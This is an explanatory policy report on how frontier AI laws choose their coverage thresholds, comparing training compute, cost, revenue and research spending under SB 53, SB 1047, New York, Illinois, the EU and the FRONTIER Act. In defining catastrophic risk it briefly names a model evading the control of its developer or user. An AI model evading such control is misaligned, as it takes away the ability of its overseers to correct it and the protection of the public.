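# Choosing the trigger metric for frontier AI obligations: compute, cost, revenue, users or capability scores

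## What a trigger metric decides, and what current laws use

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company may have to publish a safety plan, test its models for dangerous abilities, or report accidents to a government agency. Legislators wrote these laws for a handful of firms, and nearly everyone else who builds or uses AI falls outside them. To decide which companies are covered, the legislatures that have acted so far have mostly used numerical thresholds. The European Union counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois count the same operations and also consider the company's revenue. Other laws and proposals use the cost of a training run, research spending, the number of users, or a model's scores on capability tests.

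A trigger metric is the measured quantity that determines whether a legal duty applies, and its threshold is the value at which the duty begins. In a speed limit, for example, the metric is speed and the threshold might be 50 kilometres an hour.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, bases a developer's obligations on training compute and revenue. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer whose largest model took 10^26 operations or fewer to train has no obligations under the law. A developer above that threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Heavier obligations apply if the developer and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. (An affiliate is a company that controls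 the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it.) Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from models that it uses only in-house.

The same threshold can determine who faces fines. Under New York's version of the law, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers above the revenue threshold.

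### Why lawmakers count a proxy

Legislators care about harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or other mass-casualty weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

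Nobody can measure that risk in a model that does not exist yet. It is hard to measure even in a finished model, because it depends on who gets access and what safeguards the developer adds, and what tests find depends on how hard the testers looked. So lawmakers use a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the risk itself.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" both by the danger it posed and by the computation used to train it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the two definitions. The first covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make weapons. Applying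 this definition takes judgement, and engineers could reasonably disagree about the same model. The order therefore included a second definition, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote a detailed one. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. An engineer can check a training plan against these thresholds with simple arithmetic.

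This convenient definition uses training operations as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that stacked proxies of this kind easily stop tracking what they were meant to track. One reason is Goodhart's law: a measure stops measuring well once people have reason to target it. But under a vague definition, a company that cannot tell whether the law applies may spend heavily on duties it does not owe, or skip duties it does owe and pay a penalty later, while the public gets weaker protection and more litigation.

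Revenue, research spending and user numbers are also proxies for risk, but they describe the developer and its user base rather than the model. Revenue and research spending indicate who has the means to build a dangerous model, and user numbers indicate how many people a faulty one would reach.

### Counting operations

A computer trains a model by doing arithmetic on a very large scale: it predicts the next piece of text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over. One such arithmetic step, usually a multiplication or an addition of two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. (Engineers also quote the speed of a chip in operations per second, often with nearly the same abbreviation. The laws count operations, never speed.)

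For the main phase of training, a standard approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens of training data)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the computer works out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, just over the European threshold of 10^25. The American threshold is ten times higher, and a developer could pass it by training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens.

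The same total can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each performs per second, and the training time in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in a well-run training job, so 25,000 of them need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. Both methods use figures that a developer has to settle before training starts.

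A law still has to specify which operations count toward the total. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) or other material modification by the developer. A company that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which crosses the 10^26 threshold even though neither stage does so alone.

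### Models, companies and two kinds of error

A model-based trigger depends on a property of a single model. Training compute is the usual one, but test scores would also qualify. An entity-based trigger depends on a property of the company, such as its revenue or research budget. SB 53 uses one of each. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" as a developer of such a model that also passes the $500 million revenue test. User numbers don't fit neatly into either category. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, counts the users of a single service, which may run on several models and belong to a company that owns many services.

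Any proxy will sometimes cover firms that pose little risk (over-inclusion) and miss firms that pose serious risk (under-inclusion). Suppose a firm trains a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but poor data makes it weaker than models anyone can download for free. SB 53 would still cover that firm. Now suppose another firm uses only 10^24 operations to train a small model on the outputs of a much stronger one, a method called distillation. Even if the small model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the firm would have no obligations under SB 53, because it used only a hundredth of the computing that the threshold requires.

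The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, requires the official who may adjust its thresholds to choose levels that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out those whose activities do not (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). California's legislators preferred, for now, to risk covering too few developers rather than too many. In the findings of SB 53, they say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but concede that these companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

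Joining two metrics with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and", so this choice also shifts the balance between the errors. SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, used each in turn. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *or* if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so that efficient future models would not escape coverage. The final version dropped the performance clause and covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that the change made no difference in the short term, since a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million. It would have begun to exempt developers as computing grew cheaper.

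### The laws and bills

The table covers three laws in force, two state laws that take effect in January 2027, two measures that failed or did not last, a pending bill, and the *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Anthropic develops the Claude models and would be subject to the rule it proposes.

| Measure | Trigger metric and threshold | Whom it binds | Status, early December 2026 |
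|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption; the European Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or impact | Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" | In force; duties on these models began August 2, 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing such models (reporting duties) | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
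| California SB 1047, final text | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP and training cost above $100 million; for fine-tuned versions of such models, at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost above $10 million | Developers of "covered models" | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
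| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same two thresholds as SB 53 | Same two tiers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two thresholds as SB 53 | Same two tiers | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Very large online platforms and search engines, with or without AI | In force |
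| FRONTIER Act bill (H.R. 9925) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; large tier: over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending; very large tier: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Frontier, large and very large frontier developers | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's proposal | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and either AI-derived revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Developers that meet both conditions | A company's proposal, without legal force |

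Three of the nine rows, those for California, New York and Illinois, share the same pair of numbers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with thresholds based on compute cost, but Mondaq reported that she had already agreed with legislators to replace them with California's revenue test. She signed that amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California's almost word for word, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the 10^26 figure for the Act as signed. Illinois added a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor Pritzker signed the Act on July 6, 2026, according to the National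 Law Review.

Rules with similar dollar thresholds can cover different companies. The three states count gross revenue from every source, so a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model. Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue derived from AI. Both that proposal and the FRONTIER Act bill use a threshold of $1 billion in research spending, but the proposal applies it to a single year and the bill to a three-year total, which averages about $333 million a year. The bill also requires a company to meet both its revenue and spending tests, while Anthropic's proposal requires only one. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would therefore meet Anthropic's company test but not the bill's.

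Under the EU's AI Act, a model that passes 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission may also designate a model below that figure based on other evidence, including test results and user numbers. By contrast, the American placeholder of 2023 covered all models above its compute figure and no others.

No measure in the table relies on capability scores alone. Utah's HB 286, which failed, combined compute, revenue and user thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers using more than 10^26 operations, put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, and required those large developers to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

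The FRONTIER Act is the table entry most likely to change. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. Each higher tier adds duties to those below it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would need a published framework and a yearly audit, and very large developers would also have to retain a licensed outside body to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate. The July text would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its stated targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws.

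On November 19 Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Neither account describes a change to the coverage tiers. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. As of December 2, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

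### Four tests for a trigger metric

A trigger metric can fail in several ways that have little to do with one another, so it helps to test for them separately.

The metric should track risk, so that the law rarely misses a dangerous developer or covers a safe one. A metric can track risk well when the law takes effect but poorly two years later, because developers have learned to get the same capability from less compute.

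A trigger metric should be countable, meaning that others can repeat the method and get the same number, and that someone other than the developer can check it. A figure that exists only in a company's private logs meets the first condition but may not meet the second.

A trigger metric should be hard to game, meaning that a developer should not be able to get below the threshold without becoming less dangerous. Without the affiliate clauses in the state laws, for example, a company with $10 billion in sales could escape the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

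Developers should be able to know in advance whether the law will apply to them, because a safety plan takes months to write and some duties fall due before or at release. SB 53 allows for this by applying to anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold.

California's SB 53 added Section 22757.14 to the state's Business and Professions Code. The section requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under subsection (b), the department must consider how far a person can determine, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the definitions will apply, with earlier determinations preferred. It must also consider how complex that determination is, with simpler ones preferred, and should aim for definitions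 that parties other than the developer can verify. The remaining factors are stakeholder input and consistency with international standards and federal rules.

In subsection (b), the item on early determination corresponds to the test of advance knowledge, and the items on simplicity and outside verification together correspond to the test of countability. The subsection has no item on gaming, although a number that outsiders can verify is harder to falsify. It also doesn't mention risk directly. Subsection (a) comes closest to addressing risk, through two verbal proxies. It aims for the definitions to cover models and developers "at the frontier" and, for the top tier, developers that are "well-resourced".

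The Legislature asked for earlier and simpler determinations only "if possible", so the department can also trade the criteria off against one another. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

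## The case for measuring the training run: compute and cost

California's Department of Technology must look for definitions that a developer can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Supporters of training compute base much of their case on these same two qualities. The fullest defences of the metric are *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a law journal article.

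The two papers make nearly the same argument. More compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more harm if misused. A developer that cuts compute to escape the law will usually end up with a weaker model. Developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts, early enough to tighten security before there is a model worth stealing. Cloud companies that rent out the chips already bill by the chip-hour, so they can help confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. Because large training runs are expensive, the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

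Neither paper offers compute as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

### Scaling laws

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing them. To score a model, they give it text that it has not seen before and check how much probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The resulting score is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute (C) grows:

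loss is proportional to C^(−0.05)

The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. If C rises tenfold, the loss falls by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Another 11 percent drop takes another tenfold increase in compute. These gains are small for the compute used, but the curve held while compute grew by a factor of about 100 million. However, the largest models in the study had only 1.5 billion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually.

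Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and compute predicts that less exactly than it predicts loss. Meta's Llama 3 family gives a fairly clean comparison, because Meta trained three sizes of model by similar methods on about 15 trillion tokens each. The smallest took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, the middle one 6 × 10^24 and the largest 3.8 × 10^25. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, as 32.8, 46.7 and 51.1 percent. Scores rose with compute, but the first increase in compute, about ninefold, added 14 points and the second, about sixfold, added only 4. (Meta also used the largest model to improve the smaller ones after their main training, which narrowed the gap.) Compute predicts scores less well across companies that use different data and methods, and some models do well on far less compute than their rivals.

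Particular abilities can also appear abruptly. Pistillo and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a model that gets more digits right still receives no credit until the whole answer is right. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the exact answer is often what matters. If they are right, compute is a poor predictor of when any one dangerous ability will appear, but regulators have even more reason to examine a model larger than any tested so far.

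### Estimating training compute

Kaplan and colleagues got the 6 in the standard formula (6 × parameters × tokens) by counting multiplications and additions. A prediction takes one of each per parameter, because the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. Correcting the model takes two more of each per parameter, one pair to work out how the parameter should change and one pair to pass the error back to the previous layer.

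The formula omits some smaller items, chiefly the computation needed to compare each token with the others in the same passage. Kaplan and colleagues left that out because it adds little unless the passages are very long relative to the model's size.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's three models, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

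Meta published the same figure. It is nearly four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so the Act would presume that the model poses systemic risk. But it is 38 percent of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the model would not count as a frontier model under that law. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

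An outsider can do the same calculation, but needs to know which parameters to count. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, and the formula should include only the parameters active for a given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a training compute of 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold. Using the advertised trillion parameters instead would give 9 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

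### A first filter

Heim and Koessler compare a compute threshold to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments. The agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough assessment only if it does. Similarly, the developer of a model above the compute threshold would notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and assess its risks. The findings would determine which safeguards the law requires. Some precautions, such as strong security, could apply from the start, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

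A crude metric can justify duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as giving notice, but expensive or lasting duties need better evidence of danger. Stricter duties also call for a higher threshold. When Heim and Koessler wrote in mid-2024, the leading models were at roughly 10^25 operations, and no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would concentrate attention on the few models with unfamiliar abilities but miss some dangerous ones below it. Setting the threshold at 10^25 would give more margin for error, though it would also cover more models that might turn out to be harmless.

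Current laws follow this rule fairly well. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. California's SB 53 does not allow this, but compute alone triggers only its lighter duties. The heavier ones also depend on the size of the company, whereas Heim and Koessler propose that the regulator look next at what the model can do.

Using compute as a filter also has an economic defence. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation rather than on an evaluation of a system's actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published the following month in the AI newsletter Transformer, answers that someone still has to decide which systems to evaluate. Tests for dangerous abilities are slow and expensive. If the law required them for every new model,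 developers would run thousands of evaluations on models that obviously could not help anyone build a weapon, and many start-ups could not afford this. With a compute threshold, only models above it need testing, and a company that can pay for a training run that large can also pay for the tests.

The argument is convincing as a case for having some easy-to-apply filter, but less convincing as a case for compute in particular, since a threshold based on revenue or spending would also spare start-ups. Transformer replies that the alternatives have less to do with how well a model performs, and that regulators can measure many of them only after release, when it may be too late. That is true of user numbers, but regulators can measure the cost of a training run before release because the developer has to budget for it in advance.

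### From operations to dollars

To turn a compute threshold into money, one needs the speed of a chip and the price of renting it:

cost = (operations ÷ useful operations per chip per second ÷ 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Suppose an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million.

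Both assumptions are open to dispute. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later updates, reports that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. That is 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, and at that speed the cost of 10^26 operations rises to about $162 million. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million. They assumed a price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they called rather optimistic, and their total implies about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, twice the speed of the Llama run. None of these cost figures includes salaries or the experiments that precede the final run.

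A company that spends between $70 million and $160 million on computing for a single run can probably afford to write a safety plan. At the European threshold, the same estimates give a cost of $7 million to $16 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A compute threshold therefore protects small firms only if it is high enough, and a fixed threshold protects them less as chips get cheaper.

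### SB 1047's double test

SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required the developer to make a reasonable assessment of that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A company therefore could not have avoided the threshold by negotiating a discount or using chips it already owned, and later price changes would not have affected a run already under way. The dollar figure would have risen with inflation each year from 2026.

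Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said "We're not looking to cover startups" when he announced the cost test at a public event, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. A press release from his office said that training any model above the compute threshold would cost more than $100 million. If that was right, as *Legal Considerations* also assumed, the cost test would have exempted no models at first. On Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million, though, it would have exempted some models from the day the bill took effect.

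The table shows how the result of the double test changes with the price of computing, with chip speed fixed at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It leaves out the adjustment for inflation.

| Price of a chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Training compute above which SB 1047 would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
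| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

If a start-up trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the bill covers it when chips cost $2 an hour and training costs $167 million, but not when chips cost $1 an hour and training the same model costs $83 million. A rule based on compute alone would cover the start-up at either price. Higher prices would not have brought smaller models under the bill, because the compute test would still apply.

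Faster chips reduce the cost of a training run, just as cheaper ones do. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that initially costs $139 million would cost less than $100 million after about a year. After a little over four years, only runs above 2.9 × 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million.

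Heim and Koessler stress that cheaper hardware affects who can train a model of a given size but does not change what that model can do. Raising the threshold to spare small firms therefore means accepting more risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) warned in its analysis of the bill that legislators might have to change the dollar figure themselves if the cost of a 10^26 model fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harms.

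The bill gave a state agency power over the compute thresholds from 2027 but none over the dollar amounts, so the cost test would also have limited how far the agency could extend the law. At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold below that would not have brought any more models under the law.

The rule for fine-tuning worked similarly. On the same assumptions, its 3 × 10^25-operation minimum would cost about $42 million, so its $10 million test would have mattered only if the agency lowered the compute figure or prices fell by about three-quarters. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the bill's campaign site, presents the $10 million test as a permanent protection that no agency could remove.

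Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, told Wiener in a letter that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage start-ups routinely exceeded it in training costs. It cited start-ups that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of computing for a single model, so a company that raised $150 million and spread it over salaries, data and several models would not have reached the threshold.

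The firm also predicted in its letter that advancing technology would soon bring many start-ups under the bill. That is a fair objection to a compute threshold alone. Under the double test, however, cheaper computing exempts models by lowering their training cost, and start-ups would have come under the bill only if their training budgets also grew past $100 million. The firm's objection to the fine-tuning rule was stronger, because that rule had no cost test when the firm wrote on August 2. The bill's author added the $10 million figure later that month.

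After the veto, California dropped the cost of the training run in favour of company revenue, and New York later did the same.

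## The case for measuring the company: revenue and research spending

A law can also pick out AI developers by their size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a July 2025 paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for this approach. It proposes applying the law to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. California and New York chose revenue instead, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require a company to meet both tests.

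### Why look at the whole developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with the weaknesses of the two usual approaches. One, regulating how people use AI, places duties on users, who can seldom detect a flaw that a model acquired in training. These duties can also apply very widely. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm would influence who saw the advertisement.

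The other approach is to regulate models above a compute threshold. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better than its predecessors partly because it worked through a problem at length before answering. Much of that computation happens after training, so a count of training operations leaves it out.

But Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that some serious failures have little to do with the properties of any model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might hire a saboteur without proper checks, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to catch such mistakes. Rules about how the developer tests and releases its models would not prevent any of this.

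Models can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks information about making pathogens, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable in its own tests, but the agent could get the information from the weaker model. A hundred small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below the compute threshold. And if a developer uses a flawed model to train later models or monitor the company's security, the flaw can affect systems that seemed sound.

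Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedents are banking and insurance. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, and a bank's duties often depend on its size. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the difference arises because a manufacturer rarely does anything to make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's controls can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

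The comparison works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but less well for one whose parameters anyone can download, because better management at the company can do little about the downloaded copies.

Company-wide duties would also avoid the need to define how much change makes a model new. A law that requires a report with each new model has to draw that line, because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency they have found in the systems they train, store or run. Developers would also report any decision made between those dates that was likely to greatly increase capability or add serious risk.

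These arguments concern what the duties should cover, so they don't establish that spending should be the trigger. A legislature could accept them and still use compute, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. They describe a law that would place company-wide duties on any developer that had trained one model with 10^26 operations, and call it a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, which California enacted two months later, comes close to that design. Compute is its first trigger, but the larger developers' safety frameworks must also cover internal governance and the protection of unreleased models from theft.

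### A threshold of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or that plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means work on advanced models, trained on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of giving them broad abilities that match or exceed those of a typical person. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine several conditions.

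Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main advantage of measuring the company is that the trigger would stay useful for longer, because the companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly than models and training methods do. Legislators without technical training can also understand a budget more easily. A high threshold spares start-ups and lets a small regulator concentrate on the leading American developers (between five and ten, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count).

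A trigger based on research spending would also give early notice, because it would cover a new laboratory that planned to spend $3 billion this year before the laboratory had trained anything. It would also cover a company that spent $1.5 billion a year on many small models and never used 10^26 operations on any of them. The California, New York and Illinois laws do not cover such a company.

The definition of covered research is a weak point, because a company could describe the same project as a step towards human-level ability or as an ordinary product. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for raising hard questions about what to count, but their own trigger raises some too. These questions would rarely matter for a company that spends $10 billion a year, since almost any reading of the definition would put it over the threshold, but they could decide whether a company that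 spends $1.1 billion is covered.

A company might also try to avoid the obligations by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already addresses this tactic in other fields. Courts can disregard the separate existence of a sham company or pool the assets of related companies in a bankruptcy. Labour law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that evasion would probably be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act bill handle the problem more simply, by adding affiliates' figures to the developer's own.

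Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about the developers a threshold would miss. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a billion-dollar threshold would miss many of the developers responsible. They concede that company-based regulation might then be inadequate and that they have no very good answer. A separate rule might work if only a manageable number of smaller firms made such models. Otherwise, they see a choice between strict controls on who may possess and use AI, which would threaten personal liberty, and heavy public investment in defences.

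They argue that the leading developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks that weaker ones don't. This is a good reason to use a spending trigger for those developers, but it doesn't settle how to treat other developers.

### What revenue and spending each show

High research spending is evidence that a company is working at the frontier, and high revenue is evidence that it can afford the lawyers, auditors and testers that compliance requires. If writing a safety framework, testing against it and paying for an audit cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend 25 percent.

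Revenue and research spending can give opposite results. A retailer may have billions in sales and a small AI team, while a laboratory with no sales may spend billions of its investors' money on research. Revenue is a poor measure even of the laboratory's ability to pay for an audit, because it can use investors' money. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI can afford to write a safety plan, regardless of its revenue.

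Spending is therefore the more informative measure for an AI laboratory, since it shows both what the company is doing and what it can afford. The advantage of revenue is mainly practical, because companies already calculate it for their accounts, while few separate frontier research from their other costs.

### How SB 53 acquired its revenue test

When SB 53 came before a California Assembly committee in July 2025, it applied to any developer that had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the July 16 hearing, the bill's author agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The figure came from Anthropic, which had used it in a proposal for transparency rules nine days before the hearing.

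The committee also presented the change as a response to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group that Governor Newsom set up after he vetoed SB 1047. The group had concluded that training compute works best, if at all, as a first filter. But it also called generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" and warned against customary measures of company size that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. Gross revenue is such a measure, so the committee followed only part of the group's advice.

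It is also unclear how many small start-ups needed the protection. Before the July amendments, the bill included a finding that the 10^26 threshold covered only "highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars. If that finding was correct, a revenue test would mainly exempt developers with ample funding but little revenue.

Amendments of September 5 raised the threshold to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists this among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Others removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not explain why it chose $500 million.

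The September amendments also created the two tiers that are now in the law. The table shows what each version would have meant for three imaginary developers that each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Version of SB 53 | Revenue of $20 million | Revenue of $300 million | Revenue of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the July amendments: compute only | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
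| July amendments: compute and revenue above $100 million | No duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| September amendments: compute, with heavier duties above $500 million | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Full duties |

The September version reduced the middle company's duties but brought the smallest company back under the law. Compared with July, fewer developers had the full duties and more had at least some.

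New York replaced the RAISE Act's original test of computing costs with California's revenue threshold in March 2026. A developer now faces the same test in both states, but a revenue test misses a laboratory that trains very large models and sells nothing, which a test of computing costs can cover.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act bill bases its lowest tier on compute alone and its two higher tiers on the size of the company and its affiliates. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. The 36 months are counted back from the first day of each calendar month, so a developer's tier can change from month to month.

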